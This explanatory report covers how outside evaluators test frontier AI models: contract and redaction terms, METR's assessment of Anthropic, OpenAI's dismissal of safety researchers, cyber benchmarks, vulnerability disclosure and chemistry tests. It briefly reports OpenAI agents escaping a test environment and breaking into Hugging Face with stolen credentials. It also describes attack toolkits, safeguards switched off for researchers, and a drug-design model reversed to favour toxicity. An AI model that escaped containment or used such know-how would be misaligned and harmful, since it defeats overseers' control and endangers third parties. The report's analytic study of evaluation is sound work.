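Evaluators have also written their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an explanation of how it applies each part.

Under the standard, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned product, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and how long it had them, and says so if the access was inadequate. The dates in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra imply that SecureBio had 18 days for both testing and writing.

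SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which companies pay. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and OpenAI likewise promises its testers that their payment won't depend on what they find. This rule prevents a company from paying more for a good result, but the company can still choose a friendlier evaluator next time. Pooled funding would do more to address that problem.

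SecureBio also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. It doesn't control the company's system card, so it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's to stop people from taking its findings out of context. It does this only when it considers public disclosure appropriate, so the public might never hear about some tests.

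Before publication, the company may read the report and identify confidential business information for SecureBio to redact. It cannot remove results for being unfavourable or for revealing how the model performed. That is hard to reconcile with the terms in OpenAI's contract extracts, under which even a score is confidential if it comes from an unreleased version. An evaluator who had signed those terms could not guarantee compliance with the AEF-1 rule without OpenAI's cooperation.

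SecureBio has published at least one such score, the early version of GPT-5.5's result on its virology test, which was not reassuring. OpenAI must either have approved the publication or have agreed to looser terms than those in the extracts. This is decent evidence that the arrangement can work, although readers can't tell how many findings, if any, companies have held back.

Companies have no special say over which hazardous details are published. SecureBio withholds material that appears in BioTIER, a set of content that models should refuse to provide. It may also withhold material after consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. The university contracts had no equivalent.

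Finally, if SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. METR follows a similar practice. When a reader asked what had been redacted from METR's report on GPT-5, Sato replied for METR that the redactions were details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

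### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had already shown that it could publish criticism of a company that gave it access. In May 2026, it reviewed an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

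The assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026 also concerned automated research rather than weapons, but it is the clearest public example of heavy redaction. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic paid no fee but provided free use of its models.

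METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The redaction terms, which let METR disclose any cuts, were the same as for its November review of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

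The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods that produce a better model from the same computing power), forecasts, and details of what might slow the work down. The public evidence rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores. On that index, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably infer a smaller acceleration than METR did.

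In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement despite the redactions, but the redactions prevented readers from checking whether METR was right.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so it has no finding to summarise, and the public may have lost more information this way than through some of the redactions. A rule against redacting unfavourable results doesn't protect the public if the company can stop the evaluator from getting those results.

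According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during the relevant period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but there is also a safety argument for it. If rapid progress in AI research is dangerous, telling every developer how to achieve it could make the danger worse. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which reason explains a particular cut.

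Anthropic argues more broadly that deep access with redactions gives the public more than shallow access without them. It says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. No company would show outsiders its training data and forecasts if they could publish everything they saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but preferred the redacted report to no report. He also endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

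A committee of the British House of Commons has already asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

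Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this did not apply to sharing it confidentially with a committee. That seems right in principle, since rivals would not see the document. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, and members of parliament would probably need expert help to interpret the evidence. Both problems seem manageable if the committee appoints a few advisers who agree to strict confidentiality.

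Some evaluators object to the bargain more fundamentally. Six weeks before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued against relying on evaluators' private judgement. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because people broadly agree on how to keep accounts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. If experts still disagree about what the evidence means, they need to see it themselves rather than rely on one evaluator's conclusion. METR made a milder version of this point in November, acknowledging that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

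Cotra's objection is strongest for questions like the one METR studied, where the most informative evidence was the commercial secret. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons are often easier to report. A rival would learn very little about how to build a better model from a virology score, the version tested and the budget allowed, and SecureBio can publish these without releasing the questions. A company that demanded heavy redactions in such a report would need a much better explanation than Anthropic gave.

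### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also rely on employees willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI responded publicly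 the next day.

An Associated Press story, Kelvin Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the researchers had done.

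Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

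These accounts don't entirely contradict each other. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's policies prohibited. OpenAI could also have applied a loosely worded policy to employees whose openness had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge between these explanations without knowing what the three shared and the wording of the relevant policies.

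Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the uncertainty is bad for future evaluations. The researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator may not notice, because it is hard to tell whether someone is being cautious or doesn't know the answer.

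OpenAI's published extracts and SecureBio's principles both concern what the evaluator may disclose, so neither deals with this problem. An evaluation agreement could also specify which subjects employees may discuss and name someone to settle doubtful cases before they speak. That would protect employees who stayed within the limits and give the company a fairer basis for disciplining those who did not.

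## Cybersecurity benchmarks built in universities

Much of the testing of AI models' hacking skills needs no confidentiality agreement, because universities publish the tests, often with the answers, and anyone can run them on a released model. By contrast, SecureBio would not publish a comparable set of questions about dangerous viruses.

The main reason for the difference is that people can fix software but not a biological virus. If a benchmark includes a flaw in a video player, the player's developers can release a corrected version, and the flaw then threatens only people who haven't installed it. Most of the raw material is also public, because the benchmarks draw on hacking competitions and records of old bugs. A computer can mark the answers, so a university can score a model without a laboratory or a panel of specialists.

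### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, is now mostly of historical interest. It contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists race to find a secret string of characters (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system. In one task, the model has to get past the login page of a small website. A model scores one point for submitting the right flag and nothing otherwise. *Cybench* also splits the tasks into smaller questions, so that researchers can see how far a model got before it failed.

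The time that the fastest human team took in competition provided a natural measure of each task's difficulty, and ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In the main 2024 comparison, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in a 35-task version of Cybench, and Anthropic no longer found the test informative enough, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, an online summary of the model's system card. The perfect score is also hard to interpret, because the flags and solutions are public and a model may have seen them in training. The Stanford team had chosen recent competitions to reduce this risk, but this stopped helping once companies trained newer models. The team published every task, so there is no held-out set to check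 the score against.

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving and also funds SecureBio, paid for the work. No AI company is among the acknowledged funders.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is much larger and uses real software. It has 1,507 tasks built from old flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found the flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs until they crashed. In the standard version of a task, the model gets the old code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

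To mark an answer, a computer runs the model's input on two versions of the program, one from before the developers fixed the flaw and one from after. The model passes if the input crashes the first version but not the second.

A grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work. The acknowledgements also mention the foundation's industry partners but do not name them. Anthropic, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI have reported CyberGym scores for their own models.

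In the Berkeley team's own experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full set, 17.9%. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. By November 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had scored 85.3% on the full set, according to *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026).

That score is probably somewhat too high. A crash that disappears in the fixed version does not prove that the model found the right flaw, because developers may have fixed several flaws between the two versions. In one task, GLM-5.3 triggered the wrong flaw in a program that handles fonts, and passed because the later version had fixed that flaw too. When Ding and Wu counted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%. They also found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%), such as a "fixed" version that still contained part of the flaw. Their checks relied partly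 on an AI model and need independent confirmation, but anyone can repeat them because the tasks are public. Outsiders would have needed SecureBio's permission to audit its virology test this way.

Universities have responded to the rising scores with harder tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which a model must find a flaw, demonstrate it and write a fix. Anthropic now reports results on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym, a Berkeley-led successor to CyberGym.

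Private firms have also built tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for an earlier model, and solved none of the "Elite" ones. Such tests can still distinguish between the strongest models, at least until those models solve the Elite challenges too.

### Carnegie Mellon, Anthropic and a shared toolkit

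Some university teams work directly with AI companies. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied whether models could break into whole networks of computers rather than single machines. Five of the authors were at Carnegie Mellon and one was at Anthropic. The team built a toolkit, also called Incalmo, that lets a model choose the broad steps of an attack while ordinary software carries out most of the details.

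The team tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, some modelled on real breaches. A model succeeded if it reached at least one important machine or set of data. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with three for the best earlier system using the same model. A successful attack cost at most $15 in model use.

Anthropic published its own account of an earlier version of the study, which used ten networks. Models with the toolkit took over five of them completely and four partly. The company sells such models, but it acknowledged that this ability could make complex attacks easier for people with less skill. It also described two important limits. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the team had built some of the tools for these particular scenarios, so an attacker would need others for a real network.

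The terms were very different from those for testing unreleased models. The researchers published their code, the test networks and the toolkit. They also told the leading model companies about their results so that the companies could watch for similar attacks and add safeguards. Readers can see Anthropic's role in the author list, but an employee who co-writes a paper can influence its conclusions more than a company that only comments on a draft.

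*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) discloses more about how its partners divided the work. Its 16 authors, seven of whom work for the companies, come from four academic institutions and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the benchmark and the experiments. The companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped to run some of the tests. The paper does not name a funder.

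In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, a model must turn a known flaw into an attack that takes control of a program or computer. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

Anthropic helped produce the winning score, which went to its own model, Mythos Preview. For most models, two AI judges, one based on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude, checked whether the model had used the intended flaw, and humans settled disagreements. For Mythos Preview, only the Claude judge was used. When checked against 58 human verdicts, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes, while the Claude judge twice accepted an attack that had used the wrong flaw. At that rate, it would have given Mythos Preview only about five extra successes, too few to change the ranking. Still, a company's model should not be the only judge of another of its models, especially when a second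 judge is available.

### How researchers report a new flaw

Developers had fixed every flaw in CyberGym at least three months before the team included it. But models sometimes find flaws that nobody knew about, which security researchers call zero-days because developers have had no time to fix them. Publishing one immediately would help attackers, and keeping it secret would leave users exposed to anyone else who found it.

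The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a model crashes the current version of an image viewer on 3 June. The researchers privately send the developers a description of the flaw and the input that caused the crash. The developers confirm the problem, and the two sides agree to delay publication, usually by up to 90 days, in this case until 1 September. On 20 July the developers release a fixed version. The researchers can then publish the details, often with an official catalogue number that helps other organisations check whether they are affected. If the developers have done nothing by 1 September, the researchers may publish anyway.

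The 90-day deadline stops developers from hiding bad news about their own product. They can ask for more time, but they normally can't veto publication. An evaluator who tests an unreleased AI model under OpenAI's published contract terms is in a much weaker position. The 90 days are also meant to give someone time to remove the danger. This works less well for a weakness in a widely used encryption method, because no single developer can fix every product that relies on it.

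The Berkeley team had to follow this process because its own benchmark kept revealing new flaws. In the CyberGym experiments, models produced 759 inputs that crashed the supposedly fixed versions of programs, and 35 of these also crashed the latest versions. After removing duplicates and examining the causes by hand, the researchers had nine previously unknown flaws, which had existed for an average of at least 969 days. They then let models search 431 projects freely and found 25 more.

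Wang and colleagues reported all 34 vulnerabilities to the developers and withheld the inputs that triggered them until a fix was available or 90 days had passed. At the time of writing, developers had fixed ten. The team also found that 18 old fixes were incomplete and replaced those versions in the benchmark.

Anyone else who runs CyberGym may have to do the same work. A stronger model will probably produce more unexpected crashes, and the score does not show which of them affect current software. A company that looks only at the score could fail to report a dangerous flaw that is in its own records. Benchmark teams could reasonably require anyone who uses the test to check and report such crashes.

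### Anthropic's ledger

A university team can manage 34 flaws, but AI companies now find thousands. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find and what happens to each report.

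Outsiders can use the ledger to measure how well disclosure is working, and the results so far are discouraging. In June 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to developers, who had fixed 97. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed and another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but that were not confirmed as fixed. In November, Infosecurity Magazine published a new VulnCheck count of 217 fixed and another 4,866 reported. The share marked as fixed fell from about 9% to about 4% between the two VulnCheck counts.

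These figures probably make the system look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the reports in the November count must have been recent and their 90 days may not have ended. A fairer measure would be the share of reports more than 90 days old that developers have fixed. The counts are also not perfectly comparable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some totals fell on 2 November because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when developers release the correction, but the flaw can remain dangerous until users install it.

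The main problem seems to be a shortage of people rather than false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, the company and six outside security firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious, and more than 90% were real. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and make sure that it doesn't break anything else, and open-source developers are often volunteers. In its earlier count, VulnCheck estimated that only 9.8% of all the project's findings had reached a developer. If Anthropic reported the rest faster, that would mainly lengthen the developers' queue.

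This backlog undermines the 90-day deadline. If Anthropic published thousands of unfixed flaws at the deadline, attackers could use them immediately. But if it waited for every fix, developers would have less reason to hurry, and other people's models might find the same flaws in the meantime. Companies that find flaws on this scale should probably supply tested fixes with their reports, or pay people to write them. *CyberGym-E2E*, which also tests whether models can write fixes, could help show how much of that work AI can do.

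Despite the backlog, the ledger is a good model for other kinds of evaluation because it let VulnCheck count the fixes and publish an unfavourable result without asking Anthropic for approval. By contrast, readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic could not check the report's main evidence.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a company's model without an invitation have no contract to protect them. If they try to get past its safeguards, they may break the terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them.

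Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, because probing someone else's computer system can be a crime even if the researcher intends to report its flaws. Many software companies now offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law.

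In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed extending safe harbor to people who test AI models for other dangers, such as hazardous advice or bias. They asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed reasonable disclosure rules, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing. To prevent companies from reserving this protection for people they liked, the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualified, or let researchers appeal to an independent reviewer.

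After seeing an early draft, OpenAI adopted part of the legal promise by extending its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. It was not entirely clear which activities qualified, and the change did not give researchers an independent check on account suspensions.

Companies have since dealt with part of the access problem by switching off some safeguards for approved security researchers, through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The ExploitGym team used both programs and would otherwise have learned much less about GPT-5.5. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model had used a single tool, and none of the other attempts made progress towards an attack. The Carnegie Mellon team had earlier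 left GPT-5 out of its study because OpenAI's safeguards stopped the model from carrying out attacks.

These programmes are a form of managed access, and they solve a problem for researchers who get in. But the company decides whom to approve, so they offer little to a critic it turns down. Approval to use a model without filters also doesn't by itself protect researchers from being sued over what they publish, so a researcher who expects to report something embarrassing would still need the safe harbour.

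### Do open tests help attackers?

These tests are useful to defenders. A hospital deciding how quickly to install security updates, for example, needs to know what current models can do with an old flaw. ExploitGym also shows which protections still work. When the researchers repeated Mythos Preview's 157 successful attacks with standard defences switched on, only 45 succeeded, which is evidence that these defences are worth using but are no longer enough.

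The strongest argument against publishing these benchmarks is that developers could also use them to train models to attack software. CyberGym provides 1,507 real flaws and a program that automatically checks whether a model has triggered one, and that feedback could be used for training. An attacker could do this with a model that anyone can download. Such models are not far behind the best ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that one of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on a set of narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months.

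Old flaws can also be useful to attackers, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. The criminals who stole data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 used a flaw that had been public for two months. CyberGym's rule is that developers must have fixed a flaw at least three months earlier, but this would not protect a company that takes four months to install the fix.

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford accepted that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They released it anyway, arguing that similar tools were already available, that other scientists needed the code to check their results, and that governments needed evidence. They also pointed out that the agents of 2024 could not complete difficult tasks. That last argument no longer holds, so teams that publish new benchmarks can't simply repeat the 2024 reasoning.

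The other arguments still seem strong enough to justify publishing tasks based on old flaws. OSS-Fuzz's records were public before Berkeley turned them into a benchmark, and a capable attacker could assemble a similar collection. Secrecy would have done more harm than publication, because nobody outside the team could have found the errors that Ding and Wu found.

Publishing a complete attack system is harder to justify. Singer and colleagues argue that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and that criminals already use AI models. But their results suggest that their toolkit, Incalmo, mattered more than the size of the model, since even small models could attack most of the test networks with its help. Anyone who downloads Incalmo therefore gets help with attacks as well as a way to measure danger. The team could have published the test networks, the scoring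 method and the results, and offered the toolkit only to vetted defenders and researchers. Other scientists could still have checked the main claim, and attackers would have had to build the most useful part themselves.

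## Chemistry: small partnerships under an international treaty

People who test AI models on chemistry have much the same publication problem as those who test them on biology, because nobody can patch a toxic chemical the way they can patch a software flaw. Far fewer people seem to test models on chemistry, though. In November 2026 Reflection AI reported eight evaluations of whether its Beam model could help with a biological weapon, including a trial with 20 people, but only one benchmark for chemical weapons.

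### Why chemistry gets less attention

Most evaluators worry more about biology than chemistry. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 models, prioritizes biological threats because they are cheap and easy to conceal and could disrupt society, and includes chemistry for completeness. A virus can also spread from person to person, whereas hurting twice as many people with a chemical generally takes about twice as much of it.

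Funders probably follow the same reasoning. Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the Active Site trial, exists to prevent pandemics. The funding statements of the chemistry projects below list no donor with a similar focus on chemical weapons.

The public record suggests that chemistry has fewer partnerships, but this is hard to prove because evaluation contracts are usually confidential and government institutes may test chemistry without publishing the results. The open benchmark WMDP has 408 chemistry questions, about a third as many as on biology. The other public arrangements are small and rather improvised: a drug company writing with two outside specialists, a professor working with two doctoral students, chemists OpenAI hired individually, and a benchmark that takes up about a page of a much longer paper.

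### A drug-design model in reverse

Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It takes part in a conference series on scientific developments that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The organizers of the 2021 conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse AI for drug discovery, a question the company had never considered.

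Its software invents molecules and uses other models to predict what each would do in the body. Normally the software rewards a predicted medical effect and penalises predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers had it reward toxicity instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in under six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data. The models predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those weapons.

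Nobody made any of the molecules or checked whether they could be made. The new molecules were also unlike the pesticides, pollutants and drugs that the toxicity model was mostly trained on, and such predictions are usually least reliable for unfamiliar molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool, but did not show that the molecules it suggested were toxic.

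Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons when the world already had enough of them. This is a good argument about terrorists, who would probably find a known weapon easier to make, but it is less convincing about a government that wants a chemical its rivals do not know to look for.

Two of the paper's four authors declared that they worked for the company. The others were Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the company's software. The authors thank the conference's organisers and participants for their feedback and questions, so specialists in chemical weapons had heard about the work before it was published. They don't mention asking any government, or the body that oversees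 the chemical weapons treaty, to clear the text, and seem to have decided for themselves what was safe to print.

Urbina and colleagues withheld details of their method from the public but made them available during peer review. This let independent reviewers check the work without giving every reader the means to repeat it. The protection was limited, because they explained the main idea in the paper and acknowledged that similar open-source software was readily available. They also proposed a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethical training for computing students. The company, which sells its software, promised to restrict access to its future models.

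### Coscientist and its unreleased code

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described a system that let GPT-4 plan and run chemistry experiments. The researchers built it at Carnegie Mellon University and later named it Coscientist. GPT-4 could search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and send instructions to a robot that measures and mixes liquids. In the main demonstration, it planned two standard reactions using chemicals the researchers had supplied. GPT-4 used the wrong name for the robot's heating module in its first program, then consulted the manual and corrected the mistake. The researchers confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended products.

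They also gave the system 11 prompts asking for controlled drugs or known chemical weapons. It proposed ways to make four of the substances and tried to look up the procedures. It refused the other seven prompts, five of them only after searching the web. Nobody carried out any of the plans.

Eleven prompts are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 would comply with such requests, especially since they covered both drugs and weapons. The reasons for the refusals are more informative, because the system refused when it recognised a substance as dangerous, and the researchers expected it to miss unfamiliar ones. The preprint withheld the code for safety reasons but explained two simple ways to trick the system into helping.

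In the preprint, dated 11 April 2023, the researchers promised to release the data, code and prompts with later versions. The final paper, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, which *Nature* published that December, instead states that full release will follow only "after the development of US regulations" on AI and its scientific uses. The researchers also moved the dual-use tests from the main text to the supplement. The journal's reviewers could use a web version of the system to check the claims, and the researchers published a simpler version.

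It was sensible to give reviewers more access than the public, as it had been for the drug-design paper. The condition for full release is much harder to defend, because the researchers did not specify which regulations would be enough or who would decide when they were in place. A university like Stanford would not let a sponsor delay a paper for more than 90 days, but these researchers allowed themselves to withhold their own code indefinitely. They also wrote that others could reproduce the results with existing tools. If so, withholding the code may have inconvenienced honest researchers more than it protected the public.

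No AI company appears among the funders. Carnegie Mellon funded the work and National Science Foundation centres supported the two students, according to the university's announcement, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023). The team was free to criticise the companies, and in its preprint it called on OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to improve their safeguards.

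It was closer to Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers. Carnegie Mellon alumni founded the company, its staff helped with the study, and the university was about to open a laboratory with it. The preprint recommends "fully monitored cloud labs" as safer than equipment merely connected to the internet. That may be good advice, since such laboratories can screen orders, but it also favours a partner's business. The preprint at least includes thanks to Emerald's staff, so readers could see the connection.

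### Chemists hired one at a time

Before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI hired university chemists as individuals to test it. As with other consulting, their universities' rules against secrecy may not have applied to this work.

OpenAI does not appear to have published these chemists' agreements. If they resembled the contract extracts it released in 2025, the chemists needed written approval to publish their findings on early versions of GPT-4, even after the model came out.

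The Carnegie Mellon preprint, which came out four weeks after GPT-4, shows how much difference strict contract terms could make. Boiko and colleagues reported that the model had helped with four of 11 hazardous requests and, as far as the preprint shows, did not need OpenAI's permission to publish. A chemist who had seen the same behaviour in an early version might have needed permission to report it. Early testers could warn the company while it still had time to fix the problem, but if their contracts were this strict, they were less free to warn the public than someone who tested the model later without a contract.

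### CHEMRISK and its missing custodian

Argonne National Laboratory built CHEMRISK, a chemistry benchmark, with help from specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify molecules, predict their properties and work out how to make them. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one part of a broader method for judging whether AI models make good research assistants.

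CHEMRISK is so far more relevant to explosives than to poisons. It focuses on crystal density and the energy involved in forming a compound, which help predict how an explosive will perform. Its questions draw on a database of crystal structures and on US patents.

The first results are very preliminary. On part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 100% for understanding and 60% for synthesis. On molecular design, GPT-4o scored 40% and o1 scored 100%. The results table does not give the number of questions, but every score is a multiple of 20%, so each category may have had as few as five questions. If so, the two models' design scores differ by three questions.

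The two laboratories paid for the work from their own research funds, under the same federal programme that funded the Los Alamos study, so no AI company with an interest in the result was paying for it. Cappello and colleagues print one sample question from CHEMRISK but do not say who holds the full set or how to request access. Argonne presumably holds it, and a release review like the one at Los Alamos may limit what it can share. It is also unclear whether AI companies already have the questions.

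Evaluators in this field also seem poorly connected. Cappello and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a focused multiple-choice safety benchmark for high-risk sciences such as chemistry, although WMDP's chemistry questions had been public for about a year by then.

### What a score on 408 public questions means

By July 2025, all 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's tests had scored above the expert baseline of 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions. The lowest score was 53.2%, from a small model that could run on an ordinary gaming computer.

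The baseline is weak because it comes from two experts who worked without reference material, which chemists use all the time. Beating it shows that a model remembers more than those two people did on these questions, but it is very little evidence of whether the model could replace a chemist who can look things up.

Shanghai AI Lab also measured how often models refused harmful chemistry requests, using two other sets of prompts. These are some of its results:

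| Model | WMDP chemistry score | Refusals on SciKnowEval | Refusals on SOSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4% | 4.2% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9% | 18.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 75.3% | 29.5% | 93.9% |
| o4-mini | 71.8% | 45.4% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% | 92.7% | 81.3% |

Gemini's safeguards look weak on the first set of prompts and fairly strong on the second, so a company could give almost any impression of them by reporting only one set. Neither set reveals much about the model's knowledge, and the WMDP score doesn't measure refusals, so readers need both kinds of result.

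The WMDP score is also weak evidence of practical ability, such as whether a model could help someone obtain materials or rescue a failed reaction. Shanghai AI Lab describes the models' knowledge of chemical weapons as "extensive". But it also points out that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP's questions correctly, while earlier studies found that people with AI models did not do significantly better than people with only the internet.

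A low score would normally be more informative, but a developer could train a model to fail these public questions.

Reflection AI's results show that the test now adds little. In November 2026 it reported scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for open models, including Beam at 62.4%. The top score was slightly below Shanghai AI Lab's from 16 months earlier, although models had improved enormously since then. The method may partly explain this, because Reflection AI compared the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters, which gave the models no chance to reason first. Scores from the two reports should not be compared directly.

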